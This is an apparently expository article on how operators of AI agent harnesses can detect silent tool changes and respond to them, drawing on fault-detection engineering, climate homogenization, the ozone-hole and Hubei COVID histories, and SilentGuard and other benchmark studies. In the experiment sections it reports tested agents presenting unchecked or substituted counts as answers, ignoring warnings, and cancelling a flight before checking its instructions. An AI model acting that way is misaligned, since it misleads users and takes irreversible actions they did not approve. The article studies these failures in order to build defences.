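A formula linking old values to new ones is easiest to find in finalized past data, where the operator has both values for the same thing. Suppose a weather tool's stored temperatures of 14, 20 and −5 have become 57.2, 68 and 23. The first two pairs give a slope of 10.8 ÷ 6 = 1.8 and a constant of 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any two pairs fit some straight line, so the third pair is needed to test the formula. The formula predicts 1.8 × (−5) + 32 = 23, which matches the new value.

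Release notes can settle whether the tool or the world has changed, but they may not exist. In Chen and colleagues' census, the documentation recommender drifted while its server's version number stayed the same, so there was no new server release for notes to describe.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose the operator of the rent tool has ruled out chance and a changed mix, and considers a real rise four times as likely as a change in the tool. The prior odds of a tool change are then 1 to 4. A second rental site still shows the old level. The operator puts the probability of this at 0.95 if the tool changed and at 0.05 if rents really rose. The new odds are:

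(1 ÷ 4) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 4.75, or 4.75 to 1

The probability that the tool has changed is therefore 4.75 ÷ 5.75, or about 83%.

The prior odds should come from a log of earlier alarms and their causes. They will differ between tools, since live weather changes every hour and an archive hardly ever does. The figure of 0.05 also needs care, because the second site may be slow to update or simply wrong:

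| Chance that the second source shows the old level after a real event | Odds that the tool changed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| 25% | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.475 to 1 | 32% |

The operator can then check whether the average for 2023 has moved. Suppose it would move in 60% of cases where the tool has changed, and in 2% of cases where the tool hasn't, because of an unannounced revision. If the average has moved, the odds that the tool has changed rise by a factor of 30 to about 143 to 1. If it hasn't, the odds are multiplied by 0.40 ÷ 0.98 and fall to about 1.9 to 1, or 66%. Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the two tests don't share a source of error.

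### Residuals and the isolation of faults

Engineers have the same problem when an instrument reading on an aircraft jumps, because either the aircraft's motion or the sensor may have changed. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides the task into two stages. The system first calculates residuals, the differences between measured values and the values it predicts from other measurements. It then decides whether the residuals indicate a fault.

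*Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) uses speed and acceleration as an example. If a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second and accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, its speed a second later should be 22. A speed reading of 22 gives a residual of 0 even though the speed has changed, because the measured acceleration accounts for the change. A reading of 27 gives a residual of 5, which real motion can't explain if the accelerometer is right.

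The residual's course over time helps to show which sensor is at fault. The table compares two ways of predicting the speed.

| Fault | Prediction from the previous speed reading | Prediction from the starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor reads 5 too high | Residual of 5 once, then 0 | Residual of 5 every time |
| Accelerometer reads 1 too high | Residual of −1 every time | Residuals of −1, −2, −3 and so on |

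A monitor that compares each tool result only with the previous one has the weakness described in the table's first row. Predicting from a fixed starting point avoids this, but small random accelerometer errors then add up, so the system has to restart the prediction from time to time.

To isolate a fault, Chow uses several relations, each of which leaves out at least one component. When a component fails, the relations that include it break and the others still hold. The faulty component is the one that all the broken relations have in common. Applied to a weather tool, a public station and a second weather service, the differences between each pair give these patterns:

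| Cause | Tool minus station | Tool minus second service | Station minus second service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool changed | Shifts | Shifts | Stays near zero |
| Station changed | Shifts | Stays near zero | Shifts |
| Second service changed | Stays near zero | Shifts | Shifts |
| Real cold spell | Stays near zero | Stays near zero | Stays near zero |

A cold spell changes all three readings but not the differences between them, so residuals can distinguish a real event from a fault when the readings alone can't.

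The pattern of broken relations can be misleading at first, because some relations can break later than others. In one of Chow's examples, a faulty sensor breaks one relation immediately and another a step later, so a system that decides at once identifies the wrong component as faulty. If the second weather service updates only every six hours, the operator should wait for its next update before concluding that the tool has changed.

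The choice of relation also matters, because some relations are known less accurately than others. An aircraft's speed also affects its acceleration through the forces of the air, but engineers know that relation only from experiments, and it can be quite inaccurate. Chow therefore recommends relying on the exact relation between speed and acceleration. Chow, Lou and colleagues point out in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (1984) that a method that amplifies the signs of a fault also amplifies any modelling error that resembles one. For the rent tool, the fixed average for 2023 is a much stronger relation than a forecast based on last year's seasonal pattern.

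### Comparing weather stations with their neighbours

Climate scientists apply the same idea to temperature records that go back a century or more. A station's readings can jump because somebody moved it or replaced its thermometer, often without leaving a note. Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, describe an automatic method for finding such breaks:

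1. For each station, choose about 40 neighbours from the nearest 100, mainly those whose temperatures vary most similarly, and subtract each neighbour's monthly temperatures from the station's.
2. Search each series of differences for dates at which the average shifts.
3. Check whether each apparent shift is really a gradual trend.
4. Assign each shift to a station. Every break in a difference counts against both stations, and the station with the most counts on one date is the culprit. Remove the counts it caused for its neighbours and repeat.
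5. Merge dates that probably refer to the same shift, using records of station moves where they exist.
6. Estimate the size of the shift from at least three neighbours and correct the older data by the median estimate.

Suppose the differences between station A and each of stations B, C and D all shift in May 2010, while the differences among B, C and D do not. The method counts how many shifted differences involve each station. A has three and the others have one each, so the method attributes the shift to A. It found two shifts in the maximum temperatures at Chula Vista, California, and both matched recorded station moves, in 1982 and 1985.

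Menne and Williams tested the method on simulated records of 100 years, each with up to ten sudden shifts. It found 67% of the shifts, and 6.8% of the shifts it reported were false. When they added gradual local trends, which changes in land use around a station can cause, the share of false reports rose to 19.7%. The method often reported the start or end of a trend as a sudden shift, and it could hardly distinguish trends of two years or less from sudden shifts. Most of the shifts it missed were smaller than half a standard deviation.

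The older approach compares a station with an average of its neighbours. In one simulation, the station had no shifts but each of its five neighbours had two. The pairwise method correctly found no shift at the station in 95% of cases, while the older approach wrongly found one every time. The older approach did find more of the real shifts when there were only five neighbours, but with seven or more, the pairwise method did at least as well.

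An operator should therefore compare a tool separately with each of the other sources instead of averaging them into one benchmark. The tested error rates won't apply to a tool with only two or three comparable sources. *Homogenization of Temperature Data* (Cowtan, 2015) explains that with only two records, a scientist can list the breaks but can't tell which record each break is in.

Finding a break is also easier than measuring it. According to Chan (2024), pairwise comparison is still the most common method for land temperatures, but the size of the corrections remains uncertain. Estimates of average continental temperatures between 1880 and 1940 differ by up to 0.2 °C.

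### The ozone readings that looked like a fault

In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer above their Antarctic station had thinned sharply in spring. According to a popular story, NASA could have found the ozone hole first, but its software had discarded the low satellite readings. NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* gives a version in which the software set the readings aside and the team overlooked them.

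The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units, which measure the total ozone overhead, but kept the data. No reliable measurement had ever been that low, and the calculation method was not designed for such values. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team saw the October 1983 readings only in mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who worked on the data, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the team found the problem within hours.

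The team first suspected the instrument, since the satellite was well past its design life of one year. But readings outside the polar region were normal, which made a general fault less likely (Gavin Schmidt, *What did NASA know?*, 2017). The team then compared the satellite's readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had recorded an ordinary 300 units.

The ground station was wrong. Its observers had measured at the wrong wavelengths, according to a letter from McPeters printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). New data from the station confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference, five months before the British paper appeared.

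Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Joseph Farman, who led the British work, remembered events differently. In an interview quoted in a comment on Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. The conference summary is stronger evidence because it shows that the team recognised the low values before the British paper came out.

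In the rent example, the operator gave only a 5% chance to a real event after which the second source still shows the old level, which is what happened with ozone. Someone who applied the same numbers to the ozone data would have been 83% sure of an instrument fault. The British station was a third source, but it did not send its data to the archive NASA used. One of the British scientists wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed his low readings. The letter went to a different NASA centre, and there is no record that anyone there contacted the ozone team.

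### The jump in Hubei's COVID-19 cases

The opposite mistake is to take a changed measurement for a real event. On 12 February 2020, the Chinese province of Hubei recorded nine times as many new COVID-19 cases as the day before. Until then it had counted only patients with a positive laboratory test, but that day it added "clinically diagnosed" patients, whose symptoms and lung scans pointed to the disease. According to the official announcement, in China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, the change would let patients receive treatment sooner.

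The table uses figures from The Straits Times' *Sudden surge* (2020).

| New per day | 11 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Hubei, all reported cases | 1,638 | 14,840 |
| Hubei, without clinically diagnosed cases | 1,638 | 1,508 |
| Hubei, all reported deaths | 94 | 242 |
| Hubei, without deaths of clinically diagnosed patients | 94 | 107 |
| Rest of China, cases | 377 | 312 |

Two of the usual tests would have misled an analyst who didn't know about the new definition. Cases in the rest of China did not jump, which fits a local outbreak as well as a local change in counting. The new definition had also changed the count of deaths in Hubei, which more than doubled and so would seem to confirm a real surge.

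Counts under the old definition gave the clearest answer, because they fell slightly. The World Health Organization (WHO) kept to that definition for consistency. Its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February gave 1,820 new cases for China, compared with 2,022 the day before. WHO also asked China when the added cases had occurred. A day later, it began listing cases under the two definitions in separate columns, and only Hubei had any under the new one.

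The added patients were real. According to Worldometer's *How to interpret Feb 12 case surge*, most of the 13,332 cases went back days or weeks, but Hubei reported them all at once, so it would be a mistake to read them as one day's infections.

Anyone looking for the equivalent of a release note would have found one, but dated before the jump. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* records that China published the new criteria on 4 February and that Hubei began to apply them eight days later. China issued seven editions of its criteria in those months, and only this one caused an abrupt change in the counts. The break also limited research on the epidemic. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* notes that previous models usually stop before 13 February.

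### When the causes cannot be told apart

If every available observation is equally likely after a tool change and after a real event, the operator is left with the prior odds.

This can happen even with three sources. A station and a second service may still agree on the old temperature because they share a feed that stopped updating before a real cold spell. Chow describes a similar case with two sensors, two motors and three relations, in which a fault in one of the sensors breaks all three relations, and so does a fault in one of the motors. The sizes of the residuals can sometimes distinguish such faults, because each fault may disturb the relations in different proportions.

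Two changes at once are also hard to separate. If rents rise by 5% in the same week that the tool starts to include heating, neither change alone explains the increase in the tool's figures. One change can even hide another. In one simulation by Menne and Williams, the method missed an upward shift because a downward one had come ten months earlier.

The outputs of some tools can't be checked against an outside standard. No reference lists the pages a documentation recommender should suggest, so only the provider could have explained the drift that Chen and colleagues found. For rents or temperatures, an operator who has kept the disputed results may be able to compare them with official statistics some weeks later and tell whether the tool or the world changed.

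## Acting on a suspected change

Finding out why a result looks wrong can take days, but the harness has to handle it immediately because the agent's next step depends on it.

| Response | Possible benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | Clears a passing fault | A lasting change gives the same wrong result |
| Warn the agent | Keeps a value that may be right | The agent may use a wrong value anyway |
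| Withhold the value | Keeps a wrong value out of the answer | A false alarm removes a right value |
| Switch tools | Can supply the right value | The other tool may share the fault |
| Repair the value | Can supply the right value | A wrong repair looks like a checked result |
| Abstain | Avoids a wrong answer | The user gets no answer |
| Stop before an irreversible action | Prevents lasting harm | Delays the task |
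| Call a person | Adds knowledge the agent lacks | Takes time, and false alarms wear people out |

### The SilentGuard experiments

Dip and colleagues compared several of these responses with SilentGuard, their harness that tests results with the count identity and similar checks. They asked agents 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records, such as how many tumour samples had passed quality control. The catalogue returned only a count, so an agent couldn't check it by reading the records.

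The experiment tested seven open models: Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.3-70B, plus Nemotron-3-Ultra, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4. Each model answered every question twice without a fault and twice under each of six faults. Depending on the fault, the catalogue dropped the last condition, ignored a field, treated "and" as "or", ignored "not", reported at most five records, or added one to the count, but it always reported success.

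The experiment shows what happens after a check fails, when a harness has the same options whether the fault is new or old. It doesn't show whether agents notice a change, because each fault lasted for the whole run and the agents had never used the catalogue before.

SilentGuard handles a count in three steps:

1. If the count fails the check, the harness sends the same call again and tests the new result.
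2. If that fails too, the harness removes the count. It tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
3. If the agent still reports an unchecked count, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections it answers that the count cannot be determined.

The table gives averages for the seven models. The first three columns of figures cover runs with a fault.

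| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Only checked counts accepted, failed count left visible | 8.8% | 3.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| SilentGuard, failed count withheld | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

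The agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound runs to 0.43 when they received warnings, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. But the agents still mostly gave a number until the prompt allowed them to say that the count could not be determined. Even with that option, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, it stayed below 4% for every model.

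Leaving the failed count visible also led agents to try other queries until one passed the check, then report that query's count, although it answered a different question. This happened in 130 of the 266 wrong answers when the failed count was visible, compared with 13 of 52 with SilentGuard.

A language model could not replace the check. Dip and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge each count, with or without the results of the harness's extra queries. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

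| What the judge saw | Judge advised the agent | Harness blocked suspect counts |
|---|---|---|
| The count alone | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The count and the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the sound ones. But when the judge could only advise, agents still reported 77.4% of the counts it flagged. Wrong answers became rare only when the judge had evidence and the harness acted on its verdict.

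The researchers later added three stronger models from OpenAI, whose average share of wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%.

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Warnings worked well for Sol but not for the other two models. They also reduced the three models' average accuracy on sound runs from 92.1% to 71.8%, compared with 98.1% under SilentGuard. When the researchers told the models to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of answers under faults were wrong, but accuracy on sound runs fell to 20.4%. Outsiders can't recount these results because the runs took place on an internal platform at Genentech, which doesn't allow the logs to be released.

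### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. It also cut correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of this loss came from the fault that made the catalogue ignore "not", which usually left the reported count correct but broke the harness's own test queries.

This tradeoff can be measured by coverage, the probability that a system gives an answer, and selective risk, the expected loss on the answers it gives (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). If a quarter of all runs had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without a check, agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Out of 100 tasks, SilentGuard would give about 20 fewer wrong answers and three or four fewer correct ones.

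This trade-off is worse for faults nobody planned for. After fixing SilentGuard's design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, while correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults the check couldn't detect, such as a search that also counted words with the same stem.

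In tasks that asked for a list of matching records, new faults did less damage, so withholding answers lost more correct ones. Withholding cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also cut correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. For these tasks, withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong list does about twice as much harm as a correct list does good.

Agents can recover when the error is in their own request. In a test on nine public research APIs, the researchers gave the seven open models documentation with one misnamed filter. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. A simple check that rejects undocumented argument names worked equally well on its own, because the agent could then rewrite its query. When the documentation gave a wrong date format, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

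SilentGuard needs no second model, but on faulty runs in the catalogue it took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used nearly three times as many tokens.

False alarms do less harm when the agent can revise a rejected answer. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' supervisor used a language model to choose which final answers to veto, and 39 of the 118 answers it vetoed were correct. The later version mostly uses code to check whether an answer's numbers appear in the tool results or follow from them, and it lets the agent revise a vetoed answer once. With this version, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

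### Repeating a call or switching tools

A second call helps only if the fault has ended by the time the harness sends it. Dip and colleagues showed this with the ToolMaze benchmark by sending every call twice and using the second result.

| Tasks completed | Fault on the first call | Fault on the first two calls | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls sent once | 39.9% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
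| Calls sent twice | 60.4% | 56.0% | 27.0% |

On temporary faults, this crude method of repeating the call beat SilentGuard, which completed 47.6% and 46.4% of the tasks. The researchers had predicted the opposite. But a silent change affects the second call in the same way as the first, and in the catalogue tests repeating the call left 74.4% of answers wrong.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reports the same pattern in the weakest of five agents. Retrying raised that agent's success rate after timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but the rate stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 when the data was outdated.

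Repeating a call can also do damage. On ToolMaze, sending calls twice duplicated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A harness should therefore automatically repeat only calls that read data.

If the fault persists, another tool may be able to provide the answer. In the experiments by Panthi and Abdelfattah, most of the benefit of a warning came from listing alternative tools. The operator should prepare this list in advance and leave out tools that share a supplier with the suspect one.

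### Wrong repairs marked as verified

Dip and colleagues also let the harness repair a failed count. It recounted the records by other routes and released the new number if one of those routes passed its own check. On the six original faults this worked well, with 57.3% of answers correct and only 3.0% wrong.

On the new faults, repair gave 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks, compared with 53 for SilentGuard. The 49 extra wrong answers were repairs that the harness had marked as verified. In 34 of these, part of the database had failed to respond. The catalogue gave the right count in 16 of the 36 tasks with this fault without any check, but in only two after repair. Every route led to the same incomplete database, so a wrong count could pass the check.

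Repair did correct every answer under another new fault, in which the catalogue skipped some records. But a user can't distinguish a wrong count marked as verified from a right one. Repair is safer once someone has identified the cause and tested the correction on known results. For example, a harness can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius after checks against several past temperatures have confirmed that the unit changed.

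### Stopping before an irreversible action

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Some acted before noticing the problem. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight and then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool result in 74% of the failures.

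The tasks covered many reasons to stop, not only faulty tools, but the results give an operator little reason to let the agent decide whether to stop. The harness can instead identify which tools change something rather than only read data, and block those tools until the values they depend on have passed their checks.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes a pause that blocks the next call without ending the task. Depending on what is missing, the harness asks the user a question, runs a limited further check or hands over to a person, and it records the reason and the outcome. The person needs to see the suspect value, the check it failed, the last result that passed and the pending action.

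### An expected-cost rule

The choice between using and withholding a value depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the value is wrong, W the cost of acting on a wrong value and N the cost of giving no answer. Using the value has an expected cost of p × W, so the harness should withhold it if:

p × W > N, or p > N ÷ W

Franc and colleagues trace this rule to work published in 1970. The certainty of the check determines p. If an exact check fails, the value is almost certainly wrong, unless one of the check's assumptions is false. The value may still be more likely right than wrong after a learned check fails.

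Suppose an agent is choosing a hotel near a conference centre and the tool that reports distances may have changed its unit. If the harness withholds the distance, the traveller has to look it up, which takes $6 worth of their time. If the agent books a refundable room in the wrong place, rebooking takes $10 worth of time. If the room is non-refundable, the mistake costs $600.

| Result of the check | Chance that the distance is wrong | Expected cost, refundable room | Expected cost, non-refundable room |
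|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a learned check | 0.2% | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| Fails a learned check | 37% | $3.70 | $222 |
| Fails an exact check | 98% | $9.80 | $588 |

The first two probabilities assume that one result in 100 is wrong and that the check performs as well as Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor did, and the 98% is itself an assumption.

For the refundable room, the harness should withhold the distance only if p exceeds 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The agent can book the room after a failed learned check and tell the traveller about the doubt, but the harness should withhold the distance after a failed exact check. For the non-refundable room, the limit is 1%, so either failure should stop the booking. Even after a pass, the remaining risk of $1.20 justifies paying a few cents to query a second source.

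The estimates can be rough. For the non-refundable room, the decision after a failed learned check is the same whether p is 5% or 90%. But W should include later harm, such as further bookings based on a wrong distance saved in the agent's notes.

SilentGuard uses a simpler rule that doesn't account for these consequences. If a check has held on n sound results, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1 ÷ (n + 2). When a value fails the check, SilentGuard withholds it if the estimated rate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 sound results, and otherwise only warns. No learned check reached that number in the experiments. The rule is too lenient for irreversible actions because most agents ignored warnings.

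### Testing the arrangement with planted faults

An operator can find out whether the checks and responses work by deliberately changing a tool's results:

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks several times with the unaltered tool, and store every result.
2. Replace one kind of result with a plausible wrong one, such as 72.5 for 22.5, in every later call.
3. Confirm that the fault occurs when intended, keeps the type of the value and changes nothing else.
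4. Run the tasks again with the checks switched off, then with them switched on.
5. Run the unaltered tool with the checks switched on, to count false alarms.

Code placed between the agent and its tools can make these changes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that does this for MCP. It can repeat the same schedule of faults and needs no changes to the agent or the server. Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck replays stored results with one altered, so the developer can test a fix against the same fault. In one AgentCheck test, the tool returned India's population from the 2011 census instead of the current figure. Three of five agents presented it as current, although the result included the year.

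The repeated runs in the first step matter because the same agent can behave differently each time. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Someone who makes a single comparison could therefore blame the fault for an ordinary difference.

The set of faults should include changed units, changed defaults, shortened lists and old copies of data. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replaced Celsius with Fahrenheit in the description of a tool's arguments. Of the four kinds of interface change it tested, changed units were the hardest for the models. That change was documented, so an operator testing for a silent change should leave the description as it was. The agent should first complete some tasks with the original tool. Otherwise the fault is present from the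 start, and the test misses the effect of experience that the change has made outdated.

The log should record when the agent received evidence against the wrong value. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted a fault in which an airline tool confirmed a change to a reservation but didn't make it. The agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of these they never saw the unchanged reservation, and in 27 they saw it only after relying on the confirmation. In only 17 did they ignore evidence they already had. The other 84 runs needed an earlier check, because a better warning about evidence the agent hadn't yet seen would not have helped.

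In 26 of the 27 late cases, the agent no longer stood by the false confirmation at the end. A test that graded only the final message would miss that the agent had already acted on the false confirmation or passed it on to the user.

### After a change is confirmed

Once the operator knows that a tool has changed, the first task is to quarantine the results that the change may have affected. If a nightly reference call that reveals the change passed on 3 November and failed on 4 November, the suspect results are those produced since the 3 November pass. A standing fault has no such date, so every stored result is suspect.

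The harness's log should show which answers, files and actions used the suspect results. If a tested formula links the old and new values, the operator can convert the stored results, keeping the originals and marking the conversion. Otherwise the agent has to fetch the values again from a reliable source. The operator should also reverse any actions that can still be reversed and tell the people who received wrong answers.

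The old behaviour may survive in the agent's memory files, saved scripts and example conversations. The operator should correct or delete these and put the new rule next to the user's request. The agents tested by Xu and colleagues were far more likely to follow a rule placed there than one in the system prompt. The reference recordings, expected units and statistical baselines also need new, dated versions. Rerunning the planted faults then shows whether the updated checks still work.

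The provider needs the exact call, the old and new results, the times and any version numbers. The operator should ask when the change took effect and whether it was intended, because the answer may extend or shorten the period under quarantine. If the provider keeps the new behaviour, the operator can adapt the harness to it or remove the tool from the agent's list.
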